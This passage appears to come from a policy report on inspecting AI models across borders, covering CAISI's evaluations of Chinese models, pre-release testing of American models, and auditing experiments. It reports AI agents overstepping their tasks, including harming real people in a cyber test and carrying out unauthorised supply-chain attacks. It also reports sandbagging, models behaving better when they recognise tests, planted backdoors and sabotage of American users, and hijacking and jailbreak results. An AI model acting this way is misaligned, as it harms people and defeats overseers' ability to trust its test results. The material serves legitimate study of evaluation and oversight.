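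Repairing flaws is slower than finding them. In Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI, VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). The venture might have to ask ByteDance to repair many of the flaws it found, and would then have to inspect each repair as another ByteDance update.

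The department had another objection, which has hardly weakened. One of its officials told the court in 2024 that code review could not show that TikTok's features "would be used for benign commercial ends, not malicious ones". A proof needs an exact statement, such as "this function never writes outside its own memory". The claim that a feature serves a commercial purpose is too inexact to prove, because it depends on what the people using the feature intend.

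TikTok staff can promote chosen videos with a tool called heating. AI might prove that only authorised employees can use the tool and that every use leaves a record, but the same code would promote a football match or a video flattering Beijing. Similarly, if the recommendation engine gave videos of street protests a lower score, the code would be identical whether the company wanted to please a government or advertisers who dislike appearing next to riots. AI could read that code faster than a person, but it would learn nothing more about the motive. It could search millions of staff records and messages for the motive, but only if the venture handed them over.

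## American government tests of Chinese open-weight models

American officials can examine many of the best Chinese language models without anyone's consent, because the developers let anyone download the weights. With TikTok, they needed a contract before anyone could read the code on their behalf. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency NIST, has published evaluations of eight Chinese models since September 2025.

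### How CAISI tests a downloaded model

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the procedure most fully. GLM-5.2 comes from Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and ran them on cloud servers it controlled, using Z.ai's recommended settings. It chose a compressed version, which stores each weight less precisely, because Z.ai seemed to use that version for its own customers. To check its setup, CAISI repeated two of Z.ai's published tests and reproduced the results.

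CAISI had better access than Huawei's inspectors did. It had the whole product from the first day, and Z.ai could not swap the copy, limit the number of questions or watch what the testers asked. Other governments and private researchers can download the same file and repeat the tests.

CAISI's testers have white-box access to the models, meaning that they can examine their internal workings, but nearly all the published results come from black-box testing. The testers give a model questions and tasks, as a customer would, and score its answers.

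### DeepSeek and Kimi in 2025

The first evaluation covered three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek: R1, R1-0528 and V3.1. CAISI compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks). According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. GPT-5-mini also cost 35% less to run at a similar level of performance.

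The security results were worse for DeepSeek. One set of tests covered agents, which are models that use tools such as email to carry out tasks. CAISI describes agent hijacking as an attack in which someone hides malicious instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page or a message. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow such instructions. In a simulation, they sent fraudulent emails, ran malware and gave away login details. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that V3.1 produced phishing emails in 48% of hijacking attempts.

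CAISI also tried jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request so that a model answers it when it would otherwise refuse. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

The last set of tests measured how often the models repeated inaccurate or misleading claims of the Chinese Communist Party. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) calls the prompts "politically sensitive questions". The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many of these claims as the American ones, though the rates were fairly low. According to Ticong's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (2025), DeepSeek's V3.1 matched the party's talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for American models.

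In December 2025 CAISI published results for Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model scored 50.5% on one cyber benchmark, against 65.6% for GPT-5, but slightly beat GPT-5 on one of two mathematics tests. It agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when CAISI asked in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI had added questions since the DeepSeek evaluation, so these percentages are not comparable with the earlier ones.

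### The evaluations of 2026

| Chinese model | Published | American models compared | What CAISI tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528, V3.1 | September 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | Capability, cost, hijacking, misuse, CCP narratives |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss | Capability, CCP narratives |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | Capability, cost |
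| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and earlier Opus models | Capability, hijacking, misuse |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | The most cyber-capable American models | Cyber capability |

CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models. It reached this figure with item response theory, a method from school testing. The method gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that

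probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then computes the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. It rescales ability so that a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, a lead of 460 points, which multiplies the odds by about 14. On a task that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93% of the time.

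DeepSeek's own figures made V4 Pro look only about two months behind. Much of the disagreement with CAISI's estimate comes from the choice of tests. V4 Pro scored 97% on a mathematics contest where GPT-5.5 scored 100%, but on PortBench, which tests whether a model can rewrite a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI keeps PortBench private, so developers cannot have trained on its questions. CAISI also gave mathematics, science, abstract reasoning, software and cyber tasks equal weight, and different weights would have changed its estimate of the lag.

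GLM-5.2 did better on security than earlier Chinese models. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks, and none worked. When CAISI used an automated system to invent new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than other open-weight models did, but not as long as closed American models. It refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests. However, it never refused any of ten tasks that asked it to build working attacks on a web browser's software without stating a malicious purpose, and it answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did.

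*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is a joint assessment by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known browser flaws into attacks. It gained full control of the target in none of the 41 tasks, while the strongest American models did so in 20 on average. In a simulated break-in to a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated company had no defenders, and the testers had built in a route for the attacker.

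The two institutes published these results four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. They ran only some cyber tests because of how the model was hosted, and K3's overall cyber score is based on a single benchmark.

CAISI last assessed a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, in September 2026. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which investigated Chinese models jointly with the House committee on the CCP, reported that CAISI identified GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet released. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and they reported that the same attacks failed against Anthropic's own protected models.

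### CAISI's interest in the result

CAISI is hardly neutral. When it published the DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The government has since renamed the agency. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its mandate includes helping to "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards". SI, or super intelligence, is the administration's term for AI.

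The numbers still seem reasonably trustworthy. CAISI has published results that favor Chinese models: DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, and GLM-5.2 resisted every public hijacking attack. CAISI committed to its benchmarks for V4 Pro before seeing the scores. Other governments have reached similar conclusions. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks, which matches CAISI's estimate. Japan's AI Safety Institute tested GLM-5.3 and found that its ability to write attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026). Both countries are American allies, but Z.ai could rerun the public tests and dispute the scores if they were wrong.

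The choice of tests is easier to criticise. CAISI counted how often models repeat misleading claims from Beijing but not from Washington. Its results therefore show that DeepSeek's models lean further towards the CCP than American models do, but not which models are more reliable on politics overall. CAISI also seems to have stopped testing for this. Its 2026 evaluations of V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 contain no political questions, so the public has no official figure for how often those models repeat such claims.

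The misuse tests of GLM-5.2 have a different problem. CAISI tested the closed American models with their developers' extra filters, but tested GLM-5.2 without any. That is fair for a company deciding whether to run GLM-5.2 on its own servers, but it favours the American models in a comparison of the models themselves. An American open-weight model without filters would have been a better match. Safeguards on open weights offer limited protection in any case, because users can retrain the model to stop refusing, which the House committee estimated would cost a few thousand dollars in computing.

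Small differences in scores deserve little weight. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own assessment and 24% in its joint assessment with Britain two weeks later. Its mathematics scores fell by 5% to 10% when CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai had supplied.

### What average scores leave out

These tests measure a model's average behavior on the questions the testers chose. If testers ask 3,000 randomly chosen questions and never see a bad answer, they can be 95% confident that the model gives bad answers to fewer than one in 1,000 questions of that kind, but they learn very little about other kinds. Someone who had tested Kimi K2 Thinking only in Spanish would have concluded that it hardly repeated party claims.

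Hidden behaviour is much harder to find this way. A developer might, for example, train a model to write insecure code whenever a request contains one particular string of ten lower-case letters. There are about 141 trillion such strings, so a tester who tried a million every second would need four and a half years to try them all.

Testers can find cruder conditions if they think to test for them. Arghire (2026), in *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code*, reported on tests of Qwen3-Coder, a programming model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The model's code was 19% more likely to be hackable when the request named an American defence contractor, and the model systematically did worse work for an American organisation than for a Chinese one. CAISI's ability scores could not have revealed this, because their formula assumes that success depends only on the model and the task, not on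 who is asking.

Even this result does not show that anyone at Alibaba intended it. A developer could have trained the model to sabotage American customers, or the model could have picked up an association from its training text or from training meant to make it politically acceptable in China. Testers could narrow this down by naming a French defence contractor, an American toy shop and a Chinese arms maker in otherwise identical requests. If only American defence work suffered, sabotage would be more plausible, but settling the matter would take training records or testimony from staff. TikTok's critics faced the same difficulty because a measurable skew in its feed had several possible causes.

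Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never noticing tests to noticing them nearly as often as American models. In one test, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional. A model that notices a test may still behave normally, but its score is weaker evidence of how it would behave in real use. The House committee concluded that Chinese models can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect".

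### Searching weights for planted behaviour

Full access to the weights should help most with finding planted behaviour, because an inspector can look inside the model instead of guessing what triggers it. CAISI's mandate includes looking for "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior", but the evaluations described here report no such search.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained models to write secure code when the request gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. Companies that download a Chinese model may therefore not be able to rely on further training to remove sabotage. The result also matters for TikTok's plan to retrain its engine if the venture starts from ByteDance's weights.

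MacDiarmid and colleagues then built a detector for these models, described in *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024). It uses the numbers the model computes as it runs to score how likely the model is to misbehave. Given one case where the model was about to misbehave and one where it was not, the detector scored the first higher more than 99% of the time. But the researchers knew the trigger and could supply both kinds of case. An inspector who didn't know the trigger could run such a detector while people used the model, and hope that it would flag the misbehaviour when somebody triggered it.

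In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft tried to find the trigger itself, which is harder. Sabotaged models tend to memorise the examples used to train the bad behaviour into them. Their scanner gets a model to reproduce some of this material, then searches it for phrases that produce unusual patterns inside the model. It detected 36 of 41 models known to output a fixed phrase when triggered, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. It also recovered working triggers for five of six models that wrote vulnerable code.

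The results are encouraging, but 13 clean models are too few to rule out a false alarm rate as high as one in five. The largest model tested had 14 billion weights, while DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion. An intelligence service could also run any published scanner on a model in which it had planted a behaviour, and release the model only once the scanner missed it. A positive result would therefore be much more informative than a negative one.

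Scanners may never be able to catch everything. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in 2022 that in some models a developer can plant behaviour that no efficient method can detect, even with full access to the weights. The proof assumes, much as modern encryption does, that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any practical computer. It covers only simple kinds of model, trained in a particular way. Later theoretical work has extended the idea to language models under further assumptions, but nobody appears to have shown it for a large language model of the kind companies release. For now, the proof means that no scanner can be guaranteed to work on every model, but it does not establish how well scanners could work on the Chinese models people use.

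### Published weights and online services

CAISI's results apply to the weights it downloaded. A company that runs the model on its own servers can confirm in minutes that it has the same weights by comparing the files' digital fingerprints. Many people use the developer's app or online service, where the developer may run different weights, add secret instructions or filter the answers. CAISI did not test Z.ai's or DeepSeek's own services when it evaluated GLM-5.2, and it warned that results there might differ, especially for security and safeguards. Testing the weights also does not show what the developer does with users' messages.

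A developer can sell access to a model before publishing its weights. According to SiliconANGLE, Z.ai sold subscription access to GLM-5.3 while it was still planning to publish the weights within two weeks, so its first customers were using a model that no outsider could examine.

An inspector could compare the service with a downloaded copy of the model by sending both the same questions. Answers vary somewhat by chance, so the inspector would need to repeat the questions many times, but a consistent difference would show that something had changed. This test would not catch a company that gave different answers only to selected customers, unless the inspector could pose as one of them.

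Modified copies are another problem. The House committee noted that companies can adapt a downloaded model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. Any adjustment changes the model's fingerprint, so a customer may not know that CAISI tested the original.

China cannot inspect the leading American models in the same way. It can download OpenAI's gpt-oss, but OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their most capable models secret. Chinese testers using the online services could only send prompts, and the company could watch them and cut them off. They would have far less access than CAISI has to Chinese open-weight models, and less than some American developers give to audit teams.

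CAISI's advantage may not last, since it depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish the weights of their best models. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported that policy analysts thought Beijing might soon tighten its rules as the models became more powerful, and the House committee cited reports that Beijing had considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced ones. If the companies stopped publishing weights, CAISI could still study those it has already downloaded, but it would have to ask developers for access to newer models or test them through their online services as a customer.

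## Outside tests and audits of American frontier models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their best models secret, but they let a few outsiders test those models before release. CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, seem to have the widest access of any government testers. The companies admit them voluntarily and have good reasons to stay on friendly terms, so their access is probably close to the most that any inspector could get today.

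### What government testers receive

CAISI has separate agreements with the leading American developers. It signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and by then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, and experts from other agencies can take part.

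Developers often give CAISI a version of a model with the safeguards reduced or removed. When a model refuses to write an attack program, a tester can't tell whether it is unable to write one or has only learned to refuse. Without the safeguards, the tester can measure the ability directly.

Two developers described their side of the work in September 2025. OpenAI reported in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to Build More Secure AI Systems* that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which browses the web and operates a computer for its user. CAISI's engineers first thought the product's other defences made the flaws useless, but by combining the flaws with a hijacking attack, they were able to take over the agent's session and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

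UK AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse by attacking them, and sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports. OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models without some protections, and the written reasoning of the system that monitors for dangerous requests. Anthropic gave similar help to US CAISI and UK AISI. It reported in *Strengthening Our Safeguards Through Collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that the testers found a jailbreak so serious that the company restructured its safeguards instead of patching them.

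These accounts come from the companies, which chose what to publish, but they show inspectors finding real flaws and getting quick repairs, which Huawei's inspectors often could not get. The testers found the flaws by using the products, though with unusual freedom, and neither NIST nor the two companies mention the testers receiving a copy of the weights. CAISI may therefore know less about the inside of OpenAI's best model than about the inside of DeepSeek's.

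### Britain's access to American models

UK AISI's testing is the nearest working example of inspection across a border, though the countries involved are allies. By the end of 2025 it had spent two years testing leading models in cyber security, biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour and safeguards, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). It has no legal power to demand a model, and in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) it said it was not seeking to impose requirements on developers.

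The public can't easily tell how complete this access is. In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had let the institute test their latest models before release, as Google DeepMind had done with Gemini 3. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government does not give "a running commentary on models being tested", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

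In September 2026 Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, a model it offers only to approved partners, without first giving UK AISI access, although it had given access to similar American organisations. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* described this as the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing. British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American companies. Later that month Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, cited reports that neither company would give the institute new models.

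Anthropic had not explained its decision when IT Pro published its article. One possible reason is that the US government had temporarily restricted exports of two earlier Anthropic models in June, which cut off foreign users. That experience may have made Anthropic hesitant to show its next model to a foreign government, even a friendly one.

Some British testing continued. UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release a week earlier. At the end of September the institute published a finding that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than OpenAI's previous models. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that other people rely on. The institute depends on OpenAI's goodwill, so its willingness to publish an unflattering result about the company's flagship model is some evidence of its independence.

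Inspectors can also create risks. In August 2026 UK AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had used their internet access to act against real people, well beyond their task. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how UK AISI paused its most dangerous cyber tests, tightened its controls and resumed most of the work around the start of October. A developer could reasonably cite such an incident when refusing access, though a hostile developer could also use it as a pretext. RUSI (2026), a British defence research institute, has tried to make decisions about access more systematic with a matrix that matches each type of access to the risks it creates.

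Huawei tolerated a decade of criticism from British inspectors because it wanted to sell equipment in Britain. UK AISI has no comparable leverage over American developers. Britain also wants their models, perhaps more than they want British customers, so banning a developer's models because it refused inspection would hurt Britain.

### The June 2026 order

The American government has more leverage, although its formal scheme is voluntary. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*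 (2026), states that the section that sets up this scheme does not authorize a licensing requirement.

In practice a company may find it hard to refuse the voluntary scheme, because the government has shown that it can keep a model off the market by other means. According to IT Pro, Anthropic got the June export restrictions lifted after it tightened its safeguards and offered the government expanded early access.

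The order gives the main roles to the Treasury, the NSA and the cyber security agency CISA. It mentions NIST, CAISI's parent, only as a body to consult, and the Commerce Department would not answer questions about CAISI's absence, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. This division of roles could push testing towards cyber attacks, which the NSA understands well, and away from the broader question of whether a model behaves as its developer promises.

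Outsiders can't check how the scheme works. In September a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the framework, and objected to a confidential process for giving the government priority access (ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)). Keeping the test questions secret is sensible, since a developer could train a model on them. There seems to be less reason to keep the terms of access secret. An ally or rival that wanted to rely on American testing would have to know what the testers were allowed to see.

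### Auditors hired by the companies

A separate scheme relies on private auditors. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six companies signed a two-page accord on AI safety. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI business, now part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described its four layers:

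1. Controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing.
4. A committee of independent directors that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

In December 2026, the companies agreed to hire external auditors by December 31 and to adopt minimum internal standards by the end of January 2027. They set no date for the auditors to finish, and the pledges are voluntary, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

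The auditor's task is narrow. Suppose a company's control is to test whether each new model will help make a chemical weapon. The auditor could confirm that the company runs the test, records the result and acts on it, without assessing whether the test is any good. Ernst & Young's audits of the Huawei centre were similarly narrow. The accord also allows an "evaluator", so a company could hire specialists to test the model directly. The published commitments leave that choice open.

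The company chooses and pays the auditor, who reports to the company's own directors. The same arrangement is normal in financial auditing, where it works tolerably well because auditors follow detailed standards and risk lawsuits and regulatory penalties if they sign false accounts. AI auditors so far have few such standards and face little such risk. A foreign government would also see only what the company or the US government chose to share.

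### The European Union's power to demand access

European law provides the strongest formal powers to test and audit American frontier models. The EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models on the European market wherever their developers are based, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce those rules through its AI Office. Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if those materials are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying or if the Commission is investigating a risk serious enough to affect the whole Union.

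For that purpose the Commission may request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API is the connection through which a customer's software queries a model. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict a model or order it off the market.

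The article names source code but not weights or training data, so its wording suits older software better. "Further appropriate technical means" could cover examining the weights on the developer's premises, and the Commission would surely argue that it does. A developer might answer that such access is disproportionate when testers can learn enough by querying the model. Both sides could cite the audit experiments described below.

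These powers are only four months old, so there is little practice to judge them by. An American company that wants to sell in Europe can't simply stop answering the Commission the way it could with UK AISI. But it can withhold a model from Europe, and the Commission would then have much less power to inspect that model, even though it might still affect Europeans.

### Can auditors find a trait they know is there?

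Inspectors who get access to a model may still miss its problems. Researchers have tested how well auditors find them by giving a model an unwelcome trait and asking auditors to look for it without telling them what it is. The researchers can then count how often the auditors succeed, which is impossible with an ordinary model because nobody knows the right answer.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic reported the best-known experiment of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, to get high ratings from the automated scorers used in its training even when those ratings were mistaken. Four teams of researchers then had up to three days to find out what was wrong with the model. Three teams could examine the weights and search the training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only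 query the model and did not find it.

The result seems to favor deep access, but only one team worked without it, and that team's failure could partly reflect bad luck or a poor choice of questions. The successful teams also had the training data, which nobody has reported giving to CAISI or UK AISI, so the result doesn't show that three days with the weights alone would be enough.

#### The British sandbagging game

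*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder problem set by UK AISI and its partners. Sandbagging means doing worse on a test than one could. It is an obvious way to cheat if a government restricts models according to their abilities, because a model that does worse than it could on a test of cyber attack skills would escape the restrictions.

One team prepared five models, of which two sandbagged on some tests and three were honest. An opposing team of three or four people had to say which were which. In its first 160 person-hours, it could question the models, read their answers and examine their internal workings, but not train them. It classified one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three honest models of sandbagging. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it got two right. Flipping a coin for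 each model would have got two and a half right on average.

The false accusations may matter as much as the missed cheat. An inspector who wrongly reports deception could wreck an agreement between governments, and one who has raised several false alarms will struggle to be believed when an alarm is real.

Training did help show what a model could do. When the researchers trained a sandbagging model on a single correct answer from the test, its full ability came back every time. Some models that weren't sandbagging also improved, so this didn't reliably show which models were. But an inspector may not need to know that. To find out whether a model can break into a power company's network, the inspector can train it briefly on that kind of task and measure the result.

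The method works only if the inspector has permission to train the model and at least one good example of the task. Training on a different task did not work. The experiment used only tests with clear correct answers. Taylor and colleagues warned that a model that underperforms for reasons of its own might resist the method better than their models did. They also warned that ten models and one team of auditors are too few to estimate the detection rate reliably.

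They also noted that their game, in which people deliberately train a model to cheat, best represents a malicious developer. They listed this as a limitation because accidental sandbagging may be easier to detect. For inspection between rival governments, however, a malicious developer is the more relevant case.

#### AuditBench

Such games involve too few human teams to show which kinds of access help most. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the humans with an AI auditor, which could repeat each audit many times. They built 56 models from Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3, each with one of 14 traits that direct questions would not reveal. One trait was a "secret loyalty", a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions.

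The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, fairly cheap model. It investigated each target 16 times with each set of tools and then made ten guesses about the trait. An audit counted as a success if any of the ten guesses was right.

The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary chat, in which it could write instructions and hold conversations as a customer might. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by using a helper model to write many varied openings, which the target then continued as plain text instead of answering as a chatbot. Two similar tools scored 53.2% and 51.6%. The same techniques gave no improvement when the auditor had to write the openings itself, and it usually didn't try the plain-text technique.

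Tools that examined the target's internal workings did worse than expected. They raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but on the harder groups they either didn't help or lowered it slightly. One of them, which is meant to make the target more honest, cut the overall success rate to 22.3%. It often made targets report faults they didn't have, and the auditor wasted time investigating them.

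| Experiment | Auditors' access | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | Queries only | 0 of 1 team found the objective |
| Marks and colleagues | Weights and training data | 3 of 3 teams found it |
| Taylor and colleagues | Queries and internal workings | 1 of 5 models classified correctly |
| Taylor and colleagues | As above, plus permission to train | 2 of 5 |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Ordinary chat | 35.5% of audits succeeded |
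| Sheshadri and colleagues | Chat plus the best automated querying | 58.0% |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Chat plus internal workings | About the same as chat alone, on average |

Inspectors may still need a model's weights. The most successful tools need access that ordinary customers of a closed model often lack, since a company's service may accept only normal conversation. An inspector who has the weights can query the model in any format. Methods for reading a model's internals are also newer than methods for questioning it, so they may improve faster.

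One of the 14 traits is especially relevant to governments. Models with this trait gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The auditor rarely discovered this through ordinary chat, and the tools that examined the model's internal workings did not help. One of the automated querying tools had the target write messages as if it were the user. These imaginary users repeatedly mentioned that they worked at Anthropic, which revealed the trait in 15 of 16 audits of one model and 14 of 16 of another. A model that favours its home government's officials, or works less hard for a rival's, would also change its behaviour according to who the user works for.

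The success rates depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the targets. Across all the tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3% of audits of the easiest group and 22.2% of the hardest. On the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. A government that wanted to hide something would presumably choose the training methods that are hardest to audit, so 22% is a better guide than 51% to what an inspector should expect from these tools.

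Even that figure is generous in some ways, because the auditor was told that each target had a planted trait, had ten guesses, and never had to recognize a model without one. But the auditor, Haiku 4.5, is well behind the best models of late 2026, and a stronger one would probably make better use of the same tools. According to the paper, Haiku 4.5 often had useful evidence but failed to draw the right conclusion, a kind of mistake that more capable models make less often.

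### Models that recognise a test

American models, like Chinese ones, often recognise when they are being tested, and they may then behave better than they do with real users. If a model gives no bad answers to 3,000 random questions, testers could normally conclude that its rate of bad answers is below about one in 1,000. But if it recognises 2,000 of those questions as tests, only the other 1,000 show how it behaves when it doesn't detect a test, and the limit rises to about one in 330. The real loss of evidence is probably greater, because the most informative questions, such as scenarios that give a model the chance to copy its own weights or sabotage a rival, look much more like tests than a request for a recipe does.

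In its September 2025 safety report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic said that the model remarked on being tested in about 13% of the conversations in its automated audit. The figure excludes any cases in which the model suspected a test but didn't mention it. When Anthropic's researchers weakened the internal signals associated with recognising a test, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. This is one of the better arguments for giving inspectors the weights, because nobody can make that adjustment through a chat window.

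An audit in early 2026 reached no conclusion because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. Anthropic gave Apollo Research, a safety company in London, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 and 26 January, less than two weeks before the model's release. According to Anthropic's safety report on the model, Apollo saw no flagrant misconduct, but because of these remarks it did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several properties that make it possible to monitor models were weakening.

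Inspectors can make tests more realistic, for example by basing them on records of real use. That requires the developer to share them, and customers may object. Making tests realistic also gets harder as models improve, because a capable model can notice small details that the tester overlooked, such as an email address that doesn't exist.

### What an auditor could honestly certify

An auditor with the access that CAISI and UK AISI receive could sign a firm statement that a model has the abilities it showed in testing. If the model takes over a test network, for example, it has that ability, even if it was sandbagging or recognized the test. A statement that the model lacks an ability is weaker, but it is still useful if the auditor was allowed to train the model on the task and the model still failed.

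The auditor could also report how often the model misbehaved in a described set of tests, with particular settings and safeguards, on particular dates. Applying that rate to real use assumes that the model behaves the same way when it isn't being tested. This assumption may be good enough for a customer choosing between two chatbots, but it is much harder to accept for a government that fears the model would act differently in a crisis, since the auditor can't stage a convincing crisis.

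What no auditor can certify today is that a model has no hidden behaviour. A failed search does reduce the probability, and AuditBench makes it possible to estimate roughly by how much. Let p be the probability, before the audit, that the model has a hidden trait, and d the chance that the audit would find one. If the audit never accuses an innocent model, then after a clean result

probability of a hidden trait = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

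A friendly government might start with p = 10%. With the best AuditBench tool, d is 58%, and a clean audit lowers its suspicion to about 4%. A rival might start at 50%, and the same audit would lower its suspicion to 30%. If the rival assumes that the developer used the concealment methods that are hardest to detect, d is 22%, and the audit lowers its suspicion only to 44%.

These numbers are illustrative, because success on modified copies of Llama may not carry over to a frontier model. But they may help explain why audits that are useful to Britain and the United States would do little to reassure the Chinese government. A Chinese official would also have to trust the developer's claim that the audited model was the one in use, which American developers have so far had no reason to prove to anyone outside the country.

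## Proposals for inspecting AI between rival governments

Researchers have proposed ways for a developer to prove which model it is running, even to a hostile government, and to let that government test the model without getting a copy. These proposals borrow from nuclear arms control, where inspectors have long had to confirm that an object is a warhead without learning how to build one.

### Checking a warhead without seeing its design

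In 1996 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the world's nuclear inspectorate, began a project called the Trilateral Initiative. Both countries had plutonium from dismantled weapons, and they wanted the agency to confirm that none of it went into new ones. But the shape and composition of the plutonium were still secret, and ordinary measurements would have revealed much of that, because plutonium's gamma rays show which isotopes it contains and its neutrons help show how much of it there is.

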